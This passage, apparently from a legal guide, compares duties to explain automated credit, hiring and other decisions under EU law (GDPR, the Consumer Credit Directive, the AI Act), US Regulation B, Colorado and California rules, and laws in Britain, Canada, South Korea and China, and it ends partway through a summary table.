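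Getting this test wrong can be expensive. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that only Meta had received a bigger fine. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customer reviews were too low, and permanently deactivated them if the reviews stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while they were locked out. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on solely automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. Uber has stopped the practices but appealed, and there is no final judgment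 yet.

The fine does not seem to have depended on whether Uber's software was opaque. A rule like "We suspend drivers whose ratings are too low" is easy to explain, but a company that applies it automatically still needs one of the three exceptions.

### Whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation

When a decision falls under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Article 13 requires organisations to give the same kind of information when they collect someone's data, whether or not the person asks.

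Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to have a particular decision explained. Article 22 lists human intervention, giving one's point of view and contesting the decision, but not an explanation. Recital 71 does include an explanation, but a recital cannot create a binding right by itself. "The logic involved" could also mean a general description of the system, which a lender could write once and send to everybody. The main argument for a right to explanation was that, in practice, someone who doesn't know why a lender refused her can hardly contest the refusal.

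As EU lawmakers were finishing the AI Act, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, judged in a commentary that opinion had shifted towards recognising the right to an explanation. It cited the SCHUFA case, in which the Advocate General, a legal adviser to the CJEU, thought people should receive both a sufficiently detailed account of the method and the reasons for the result.

The CJEU settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

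The firm lost in 2019. The Austrian court found that CK could not have understood how the firm arrived at her score, because it had told her little more than that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". But Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough, although it had disclosed nothing further. CK challenged the council's decision before a Vienna court, which asked the CJEU what the firm had to tell her.

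The information CK had received also appeared to be false. It showed that she had very good credit, but the phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of the rating it received.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process worked and the result it reached in their case. It reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view and contest the decision, and that they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for it.

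### What counts as meaningful information

Under the 2025 ruling, an organisation has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to someone's personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise, easy to find and easy to understand.

The judges ruled that sending a complex formula, or describing every step of the process in detail, discloses too much to satisfy the duty. The lender therefore can't comply by giving a refused applicant all 100 trees of its ensemble. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended disclosure closer to that. CK would receive the formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data would earn the same value. The expert also suggested giving her a list of scores produced with the same method over a year, so that she could check whether hers was consistent with them.

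Disclosing too little is also unlawful. The applicant must be able to understand which of her personal data the organisation used, and the CJEU stated that a complex process does not relieve the organisation of its duty to explain. The kind of outcome-based letter that ASEAN's guidance allows would not be enough, because it mentions none of her data. Proof of repeatability would not be enough either.

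Under the judgment, the Vienna court could also find a counterfactual explanation sufficient for credit profiling like CK's, where the person is told how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if her debts had been 15% lower.

It would be safer for a lender to name the data it used and say which factors counted most against the applicant, then add the counterfactual. The CJEU said only that a national court "could" accept a counterfactual as an explanation. The court also said in that judgment that people must be able to understand which data the organisation used, and a counterfactual about debts doesn't show that the ensemble used a missed payment.

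The words "actually applied" are at least as important for an opaque model, because they in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The lender's letter could be clear and concise but give the wrong reason, and so describe a procedure that the lender had not applied. In CK's case, the CJEU said that if the Vienna court confirmed that the real rating differed from the one CK had seen, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference. It did not say how closely an explanation must match the model.

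Applicants will often be unable to spot a false explanation. They have a right to see their own data and check that it is correct, but the judges did not give them the formula or other people's scores. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from an organisation, so in practice they and the courts are better placed to check whether an explanation is true.

### Who decides a trade-secret claim

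Austria had a law that generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a company's trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow this, and that national lawmakers cannot decide the result in advance for every case. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see, though the applicant should receive at least some information.

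This is much stricter than the ASEAN Guide's exception for intellectual property. An EU lender can still keep its points table or ensemble secret, but it has to persuade someone else that the secret is real and outweighs the applicant's interest. Many lenders may never need to make that case, because the reasons for one refusal reveal little about the model.

### Is it consumer credit?

The second test is easier to meet because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. The Consumer Credit Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225*, 2023) covers most consumer loans but not mortgages. According to a European Parliament summary, the directive covers small loans and buy-now-pay-later credit.

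Article 18(8), part of the article titled *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer*, gives a consumer rights whenever the credit assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". If a loan officer considers the ensemble's score carefully and then makes her own decision, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to the lender, but Article 18(8) still does.

The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The directive groups all of this under "human intervention", so an automated reply would presumably not be enough.

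A rejected applicant has to ask for an explanation. Article 18(9) requires the lender to tell her about the rejection without delay and, where relevant, to refer her to debt advice. If the assessment relied on automated processing, the lender must also tell her so, and tell her that she has a right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. The lender doesn't have to give its reasons in the refusal letter, so an applicant who ignores the paragraph about her rights may never learn that the problem was a missed payment, or that the lender had recorded it by mistake.

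Article 18 also bars lenders from using data from social networks or sensitive categories of data such as health, and from basing the assessment exclusively on credit history. These limits could reduce a model's accuracy too, if the excluded data would have helped to predict defaults, but that loss would be unrelated to explainability.

The new rules have applied since 20 November 2026, though only through national law. The Library of Congress' *European Union* (2023) explains that a directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose the means. Early in 2026, Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation*, a tracker for the financial industry, listed France, Slovakia and Denmark among the countries that had put the directive into national law. A lender needs to read the law of each country where it lends. If a country is late in passing its law, an applicant generally cannot invoke the directive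 itself against a private bank.

The directive does not specify further what a "clear and comprehensible" explanation contains. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, argues that the GDPR and the AI Act need to complement the directive's rule on automated credit decisions. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling is the obvious place to start, since the directive also refers to explaining the "logic" involved. A lender that writes one letter to the GDPR standard and adds the risks of the automated processing should satisfy both the GDPR and the directive.

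### Is the system high-risk?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. These are the systems in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, access to public benefits and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Annex III also lists systems for critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes them. The 2026 amendments did not change the substance of the list, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

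The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and she must consider that effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. As under the directive, this right applies even if a human made the final decision.

This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, according to the text in *Article 86*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. The same should be true of the Consumer Credit Directive, at least to the extent that its explanation covers the same matters.

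The fallback will therefore matter most outside consumer credit, when a person makes the decision with a system's help. A recruiter might reject someone whom a high-risk system ranked near the bottom, or a mortgage lender's loan officer might refuse an applicant after reading the ensemble's score. Neither decision is solely automated if the human really considered it, and the credit directive doesn't cover mortgages. Article 86 would entitle both applicants to an explanation.

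Article 86 would not help the stroke patient whose radiologist relied on an AI reading of her scan. It covers only the high-risk systems in Annex III, and medical devices fall under Annex I.

BEUC wants Article 86 to follow the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, because both concern an explanation that must be "meaningful". This is a sensible reading, though a deployer could reply that Article 86's "main elements of the decision" may cover less than the procedure and principles it actually applied. BEUC has asked the EU for guidelines to settle such questions. It also wants two requirements that Article 86 doesn't contain. Deployers would have to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and promptly say why if they think they owe no explanation.

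### Whether Article 86 has applied since August 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the AI Act shortly before it was due to apply. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. Many summaries say the regulation deferred the high-risk rules, which might suggest that it also deferred Article 86.

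The amendments to the AI Act did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 113 sets the Act's timetable. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces it, the original version applied the Act from 2 August 2026, with exceptions for particular chapters and sections. The amended version postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Article 86 is in Section 4 of Chapter IX, which none of the exceptions cover, so the general date still applies to it.

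The right is weaker than that date suggests for two reasons. The first is that lawmakers postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which includes Article 6, the article that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system will be legally "high-risk" until December 2027, so Article 86 would apply to nothing before then. The counterargument is that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that lawmakers who postponed three sections by number could easily have postponed the one containing Article 86 too.

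The more serious complication concerns existing high-risk systems. For those already on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III", the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. For a credit model, that date seems to be 2 December 2027, although one section of Chapter III has applied since 2025 and the wording could be clearer.

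If the lender launched its ensemble in 2025, or even this month, it can argue that none of these duties, including Article 86, will bind it until it redesigns the model after December 2027. Under a recital, later units of the same type and model share the exemption as long as the design stays the same, so a bank might claim it for a scoring product that it first rents in 2028. Deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

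The exemption refers to "this Regulation" and not "Chapter III", so its wording seems to cover the duty to explain decisions. One could object that its purpose is to spare developers from redesigning old products, and explaining a decision requires no redesign. The most defensible answer is that Article 86 is in force but most people cannot yet rely on it with confidence. A mortgage lender would still be wise to prepare its explanations now. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, advises deployers to keep preparing despite the delay and to look at the Commission's draft guidance on which systems are high-risk.

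The GDPR duties do not depend on any of these dates. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the AI Omnibus was part of a wider package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. The package also included proposals to amend the GDPR, including a rewording of Article 22 that would make the contract exception easier to use. Regulation 2026/1744 did not enact those proposals, and it provides that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, with limited exceptions. Because a separate law could change Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR, a deployer should check their current consolidated text before relying on an exception.

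### Accuracy and transparency in Articles 13 and 15

The AI Act also regulates how developers build high-risk systems. Article 13 requires them to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers have to state in the instructions what that level is and how they measured it. Both articles are in Section 2 of Chapter III, so they will not apply to credit models until December 2027.

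The Act does not rank accuracy and transparency, and a developer has to meet a minimum standard for each. If an AUC of 0.72 is appropriate for consumer lending, a scorecard that reaches it complies with Article 15 even though the ensemble reaches 0.74. The ensemble's extra 0.02 would not help it comply with Article 13 if loan officers could not interpret its scores. A scorecard with an AUC of 0.55 would have the opposite problem, because it would be easy to read but barely better than guessing. One recital of the 2026 regulation lists poor accuracy and a lack of transparency among the risks that the Act addresses, without ranking them.

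Developers have some room for interpretation because neither "sufficiently transparent" nor "appropriate" accuracy has a numerical threshold. But Article 13 ties transparency to whether deployers can interpret the output, and an accurate score can be just as hard to interpret as an inaccurate one. High accuracy is therefore a weak argument for less transparency, even if it leaves users with fewer errors to catch.

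Article 13 also differs from the other duties in that it directly helps the loan officer. It would help the refused applicant only indirectly, by giving the officer information to pass on.

### Whether a deployer can plead superior accuracy

The table lists what each law requires and the grounds on which an organisation may withhold an explanation.

| Law | When it applies | What someone must explain | Who must do it | Grounds for withholding | Applies from |
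|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Whoever makes the decision, including a scoring company if the lender relies strongly on its score | Trade secrets or other people's data, if an authority or court agrees; restrictions set by law | 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumer credit assessment that involves automated processing | The assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision | The lender | None in Article 18 | 20 November 2026, through national law |
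| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on the output of an Annex III system, if no other EU law gives the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The deployer | Exceptions in EU or national law | 2 August 2026, but doubtful for systems already in use |
| AI Act, Article 13 | High-risk system | Enough for deployers to interpret the output | The developer | None based on accuracy | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

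None of these laws lets a deployer refuse an explanation because its model is more accurate. The GDPR comes closest to addressing this argument. The CJEU has said that the difficulty of explaining a complex model does not excuse a deployer from explaining it, so the accuracy gained from that complexity is unlikely to be an excuse either.

These laws impose a duty of accuracy in addition to the duty to explain. Recital 71 of the GDPR calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. The SCHUFA judgment lists these, along with the right to contest the result, among the safeguards that a national law on automated decisions must include. The Consumer Credit Directive requires a thorough assessment and allows a lender to grant credit only if the consumer is likely to repay. A lender can fairly cite these rules as reasons to prefer the ensemble, but it must still explain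 what the ensemble did.

EU law therefore comes close to the strictest of the five approaches in voluntary guidance, which lets an organisation use a model only if it can explain the model's decisions. EU law is less strict about what the explanation must contain. None of these rules bans opaque models, and a lender may keep using its ensemble, which results in 28 fewer bad loans, if it can truthfully name the data and the main factors and say what would have changed the result.

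A lender that cannot do this has few options. It could give its loan officers real control over each decision, which would take those decisions outside Article 22, but the Consumer Credit Directive would still entitle a refused borrower to an explanation of the assessment. For consumer loans, the lender would have to find a better way to explain the ensemble or go back to the scorecard.

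## Checking which duties bind you in the United States, Britain, Canada and Asia

US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for every refusal, whether a model ensemble or a loan officer made the decision. Under most of the newer laws in other countries outside the EU, a lender's duties depend on how automated the decision is. Some of these laws also let the lender wait until the applicant asks for an explanation, or excuse the lender when an explanation is not technically feasible.

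### Specific reasons under US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US law against discrimination in lending, gives an applicant the right to know why a lender refused her. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must tell her about the refusal within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It can include the reasons in that notice, or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them and, if she asks, provide them within 30 days.

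Under Regulation B, a lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific and must be the principal ones. It is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation requires the lender to name factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even if its connection with repayment will puzzle the applicant. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

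The commentary allows any sound method of choosing the principal reasons and describes two, both of which work on the hypothetical lender's scorecard. One compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just got a loan, and the other compares them with the average for all applicants. The applicant with 50 points has 30 for a missed payment and 20 for her debts. Suppose the people who only just got a loan have 30 points each, and that 80% of them have a missed payment alone, while 20% have high debts and a short time in the job. On average they have 24 points for missed payments and 4 for debts. She is 6 points worse on payments and 16 points worse on debts, so by the first method her debts rank above the missed payment.

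Suppose that 40% of applicants have a missed payment and 40% have high debts. The average applicant then loses 12 points for missed payments and 8 for debts. She is 18 points worse than average on payments and 12 points worse on debts, so the missed payment comes first. The order hardly matters when a letter lists both reasons. But if the scorecard had 20 factors and the letter had room for four, the choice of method could decide which reasons she sees. The ensemble has no points to compare, so the lender would need a separate method to find the factors behind its votes.

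Regulation B requires lenders to give true reasons but very little detail. According to the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of employment" is enough. The applicant would not learn how long she should have been in her job, or that lower debts would have got her the loan. A letter that mentions payment record would be more useful to the woman with the false missed payment, because she would know where to look for the error.

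There is no exception for complex models or trade secrets. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a further notice with any credit score the lender used and the key factors behind that score. Listing those factors does not replace giving the reasons for the refusal, because the score may have been only one thing the lender considered. Applicants can also sue under ECOA for their losses and up to $10,000 each in punitive damages, so a lender still risks being sued when regulators are inactive.

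### Two circulars on complex algorithms

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to opaque models in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is.

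The 2023 circular dealt with the CFPB's sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons. Some lenders were ticking whichever reason came closest, and the CFPB objected that a model may have relied on a factor that wasn't on the list. If the model scored an applicant lower because of her profession, "insufficient income" would be the wrong reason. If a lender lowered someone's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of business.

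Citing either circular as the CFPB's current position is risky because the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. A lender that wants to rely on a circular should first check whether it was one of them. The CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B in November 2025, but they concerned discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not the statement of reasons.

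A lender gains little if the CFPB's circulars are no longer in effect, because they stated the agency's view of the duty and did not create it. The lender must still give specific reasons and name the factors it actually scored, and Regulation B does not excuse a lender whose model is too complex for this. The lender would lose some useful detail, especially on how specific a reason must be when the data are unusual. A court could reach the CFPB's conclusion about shopping data from the regulation alone, but a lender would have more room to argue against it.

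Separate federal guidance on model risk management covers how banks validate, document and monitor the models they rely on. It does not give applicants any right to reasons.

### What Colorado's statute requires

ECOA covers only credit. Colorado has tried to regulate automated decisions more broadly. In 2024 it passed what the legal blog Byte Back (2026) describes as the first comprehensive state AI law. The law imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, and would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision.

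Colorado's original AI act never took effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The legislature left out the duty of reasonable care, mandatory impact assessments, risk-management programmes and detailed consumer disclosures, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* (2026). It also removed the duty to state principal reasons.

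The new statute applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision about lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care or essential government services, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The definition covers any technology that computes a score from personal data to guide a decision, so both scorecards and ensembles can qualify. The statute exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning, so it may not cover a loan officer who works through the points table in a spreadsheet.

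Before using covered automated decision-making technology (ADMT), a deployer must post a notice or otherwise tell people about it. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send that person a plain description of the decision and "the role the covered ADMT played" in it. The deployer must also explain the person's rights and how to request more information, including the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

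Suppose the lender writes, "We refused your application. An automated model estimated the risk that you would not repay, and we refuse applicants whose estimated risk is as high as yours." This describes the decision and the ensemble's role in it, but doesn't tell the applicant why her score was high. The statute's text alone does not clearly require that explanation. If she then asks about the data, she may learn that the ensemble used a credit bureau's payment records, which only hints at the reason.

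The statute comes closer to requiring reasons in its provisions on human review. After an adverse outcome, a person can ask for "meaningful human review", and the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors that generated the output. A lender can't provide this information if it can't identify the factors behind a refusal. But the lender has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It might argue that reviewing 3,000 refusals a year is too expensive. It would be odd, though, to claim that a review is commercially unreasonable because the lender chose a model it doesn't understand.

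Deployers can withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant they are doing so. Fraud prevention and advertising do not count as consequential decisions, so choosing who receives the credit card leaflet is exempt here too. The stroke patient would again get no help, because the main duties do not apply to medical devices under federal oversight. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute. Until 2030, he must generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks the company can correct it.

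### What the draft rules added

The legislature left the content of the letters to the attorney general. In August 2026 his Colorado Department of Law published a draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. The draft required deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome accurately and "with specificity". They could cite "credit score and length of employment", for example, but not "internal standards or policies".

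The draft went beyond Regulation B in some respects. If the reason for a decision was a risk score, the deployer had to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In one example, a tenant has to pay a double deposit because a system rated her likelihood of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. Her letter would have to state that rating and mention her rental history and credit score. Deployers also had to disclose any single factor that led to automatic denial, as well as inferences, such as a guess about someone's socioeconomic status based on her address and past jobs.

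Two further provisions addressed opaque models. A deployer would violate the statute if it could not explain how the system influenced the decision or used the person's data, or if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons why the system influenced an adverse decision.

Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* describes the draft rules as going "well beyond the statute". A company could challenge the requirement to give reasons on this ground, since the legislature had just removed it. The attorney general could reasonably reply that the statute requires him to clarify the disclosures so that people receive "meaningful and understandable information", and that a rejected tenant is unlikely to find a letter without a reason meaningful. Still, the statute mentions rules on data and on the system's role, but not on reasons.

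The dispute matters less for ordinary loans because, under the draft, a lender that already sends a federal notice would not have to write a second set of reasons. It could add to the federal notice the information Colorado requires about the system and the applicant's rights, and send everything within 30 days. The requirement would have more effect where federal law does not require reasons. One example in the draft is a bank that sends an overdue credit card debt to collections because a system inferred from the customer's location, credit score and payment history that she was unlikely to pay. Many rejected job applicants would also gain a right to reasons that they do not have now.

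### The October redraft and the adopted rules

The Department of Law issued a new draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Companies mostly wanted to know when a system would count as influencing a decision. The draft presumed that a system had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed its output and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) set out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Crenshaw argued that the presumption "penalizes accuracy", because a careful reviewer will often independently reach the same conclusion as an accurate tool.

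He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. If the ensemble and a competent loan officer both spot bad risks, they will agree more often as the ensemble improves. But the penalty is small. The presumption brings the decision under the statute, so the lender must send a letter and offer a review unless it rebuts the presumption with evidence that the officer did her own work.

Crenshaw also opposed naming every source of data individually and giving applicants their final scores on request, since people could use the scores to work out how a proprietary model behaves. Other critics thought the drafts were too weak. EPIC, a US privacy group, warned that deployers could use some of the provisions to avoid responsibility.

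In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed on the October draft, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asks for reasons specific to each decision. Thornhill gives the example of an employer that tells a rejected applicant it considered "employment information". Suppose its records showed four months of relevant experience and it wanted twelve. The applicant would need to know this, not just the category of data, to say that the record is wrong or that the employer should have counted another job. The same criticism applies to the August draft's "length of employment" and to Regulation B.

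The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, according to the recruiters' newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), but they were not yet final in early December. The adopted text presumes material influence if the system produces something like a score or ranking about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. The deployer can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time and authority to do so. A hiring manager who just takes the top name on the list cannot show this, but one who interviews every candidate and reads their work samples probably can if she has records.

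Staney describes the letter to a rejected candidate as explaining the tool's role and does not mention principal reasons. The August wording may not have survived, so a deployer should check the final disclosure rule. The statute's duty to describe the system's role applies whatever the rule contains.

Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. A court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules, so a deployer that waits for the ruling could have two weeks to write its letters. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but Crenshaw notes that such a statement does not bind him later.

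### Why a more accurate tool can still fail

A rule that requires principal reasons can exclude a tool no matter how well it predicts. In one of the August draft's examples, an employer uses a system to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Suppose the employer can use either a checklist that predicts job performance with an AUC of 0.70 or a rented tool with an AUC of 0.90, but the tool's vendor cannot explain any particular applicant's ranking.

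If the employer uses the rented tool, it must give 77 people an accurate reason but can't, so it breaks the rule 77 times. An improved version with an AUC of 0.95 might choose better candidates, but the employer still couldn't give any of the 77 an accurate reason.

The employer could look for a reliable way to identify the tool's reasons, or have its staff make the decision independently and keep records to prove it. Otherwise it has to use the checklist, and some good candidates may lose an interview. Regulation B has the same effect on the lender's ensemble, but the loss would be smaller because the ensemble is only slightly more accurate than the scorecard.

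Employers may respond with letters that sound plausible but aren't true. A stated reason such as "performance evaluation scores" sounds specific and would satisfy most readers. The August draft required the letters to be accurate, but only the attorney general could bring a case over a false reason.

### California explains on request

California's rules on automated decisions under its consumer privacy law also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply to fewer organisations and systems than Colorado's rules, which have no revenue or data thresholds. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that to be covered in California, a business must have annual revenue of roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn most of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

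For California's rules to apply, the technology must also "substantially replace" human decision-making. It does not do so if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. California's rules therefore don't cover a loan decision made by an officer who meets this test. Colorado would presume that the score had influenced the officer, and the lender would have to prove otherwise.

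The California test is also harder to pass with an opaque model. An officer who doesn't know what affected the ensemble's score may struggle to show that she can interpret it. If she can't show this, the lender could not rely on her involvement and would owe applicants an explanation that it would find hard to give.

In California, a person who asks can learn the purpose of the system, how it processed her information to produce the output, what that output was, and how the business used it. This is more than Colorado's statute gives her after an adverse decision, but she has to ask for it. California also requires a fuller notice before the business uses the system. The business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. Exceptions include one for some hiring and admissions tools that work without unlawful discrimination.

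California's rules let a business withhold trade secrets and information that would help fraudsters, but they don't exempt a model just because it is difficult to explain. Much of this may not apply to the hypothetical lender, though Regulation B still would, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data already covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including most of what a bank collects for a consumer loan.

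### Britain's looser rules on automated decisions

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, and the new version has applied since February 2026. Organisations no longer need a contract, explicit consent or a specific law for most solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

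A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When the lender's software refuses an applicant by itself, the lender must give her information about the decision and let her make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act does not expressly require this information to include reasons. She has a better chance of getting them through an access request, because Britain retained the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

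In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU read these words as a right to an explanation. It decided the case after Britain left the EU, so British courts may consider the judgment but don't have to follow it. A lender could argue that a general description of the ensemble is enough. The applicant could reply with the CJEU's argument that she needs the reasons to contest the refusal.

British data protection law has exemptions, for example where an answer would hinder the detection of crime, but none for opaque models. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on AI in September 2026. The committee can only recommend changes to the law, so the 2025 Act still governs a British lender's duties.

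### Canada's scale for government decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use automated systems to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. It has applied since 2019, and the government last amended it in 2025. A department first completes a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, based partly on how seriously and permanently a decision could affect someone.

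At the lowest level, the department can publish a general explanation of common results. At the next level, it must explain a refusal if the person asks. At the top two levels, which include decisions about serious and lasting benefits, it must include an explanation with every refusal. That explanation should cover the system's role, the data, the criteria, the output and the main factors behind the decision.

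The directive has exceptions for national security systems but none for complex models. A department that cannot identify the principal factors behind a decision would have to choose another system, give the decision back to an official or break the directive. The duty comes from government policy, though, so a person who is refused cannot rely on it as she could on a statute.

The directive doesn't cover private lenders, and a federal bill on private AI systems lapsed in January 2025. Quebec's privacy law gives lenders there more duties than lenders in Ontario have. Since September 2023, a company in Quebec that makes a decision exclusively by automated means has had to tell the person affected. If that person asks, the company must also provide the personal data it used, the reasons for the decision, and the main factors and parameters behind it.

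### South Korea excuses what is not feasible

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in hiring and in assessing loan applications. The Act states as a principle that people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as technically and reasonably possible. Businesses that provide high-impact AI must plan how they will explain results, the main criteria and the training data, as far as technically feasible.

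Of these laws, this one gives the user of an opaque model the most leeway. The lender could argue that nobody can reliably trace the ensemble's votes, so it has done what is feasible. The counterargument is that any judgment of feasibility should take into account the lender's choice of model. An explanation was feasible when the lender used its scorecard, and became difficult only because the lender wanted a slightly higher AUC. The Act does not settle which reading is right.

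It is also unclear who owes the explanation. The duty falls on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services with it. A bank that rents a tool to assess its own applicants might claim to be only a user. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the question is unlikely to be settled soon.

South Korea's credit information law gives a refused borrower a firmer right. People can ask a financial company about an automated credit assessment, including its result, its main criteria and the information it was based on. The country's general privacy law gives people a similar right when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Both rights apply only when the person makes a request. A Korean lender that relies on the feasibility clause in the AI Basic Act still has to consider them.

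### China's short rule

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law has applied since November 2021. It requires organisations that make automated decisions with personal data to keep the process transparent and the results fair, and it bans unreasonable price differences between customers. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights or interests, that person can demand an explanation, and can refuse the decision if the organisation made it solely by automated means.

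The right is broad, but the text does not define a "major effect" or list what the explanation must contain. Article 24 also has no exception for models that are hard to explain. Refusing a mortgage would presumably count as a major effect, and the lender would be safest naming the data and the main factors behind the decision. The right to refuse an automated decision may help the applicant more, because the lender would then need a person to review the file.

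### Fixed duties and qualified ones

The table classifies each duty by what happens if the organisation cannot explain the model, or if the person never asks. Under a fixed duty, the organisation has to explain the model even if that is difficult.

| Law | Trigger | What someone must explain | Kind of duty | Main exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Refusal of credit, automated or not | The specific principal reasons | Fixed, though the lender may wait for a request if it tells the applicant of her right | None for complexity or trade secrets | In force |
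| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Adverse outcome that a system materially influenced | The decision and the system's role | Fixed; details of the data only on request | Trade secrets; fraud prevention; medical devices | From 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold |
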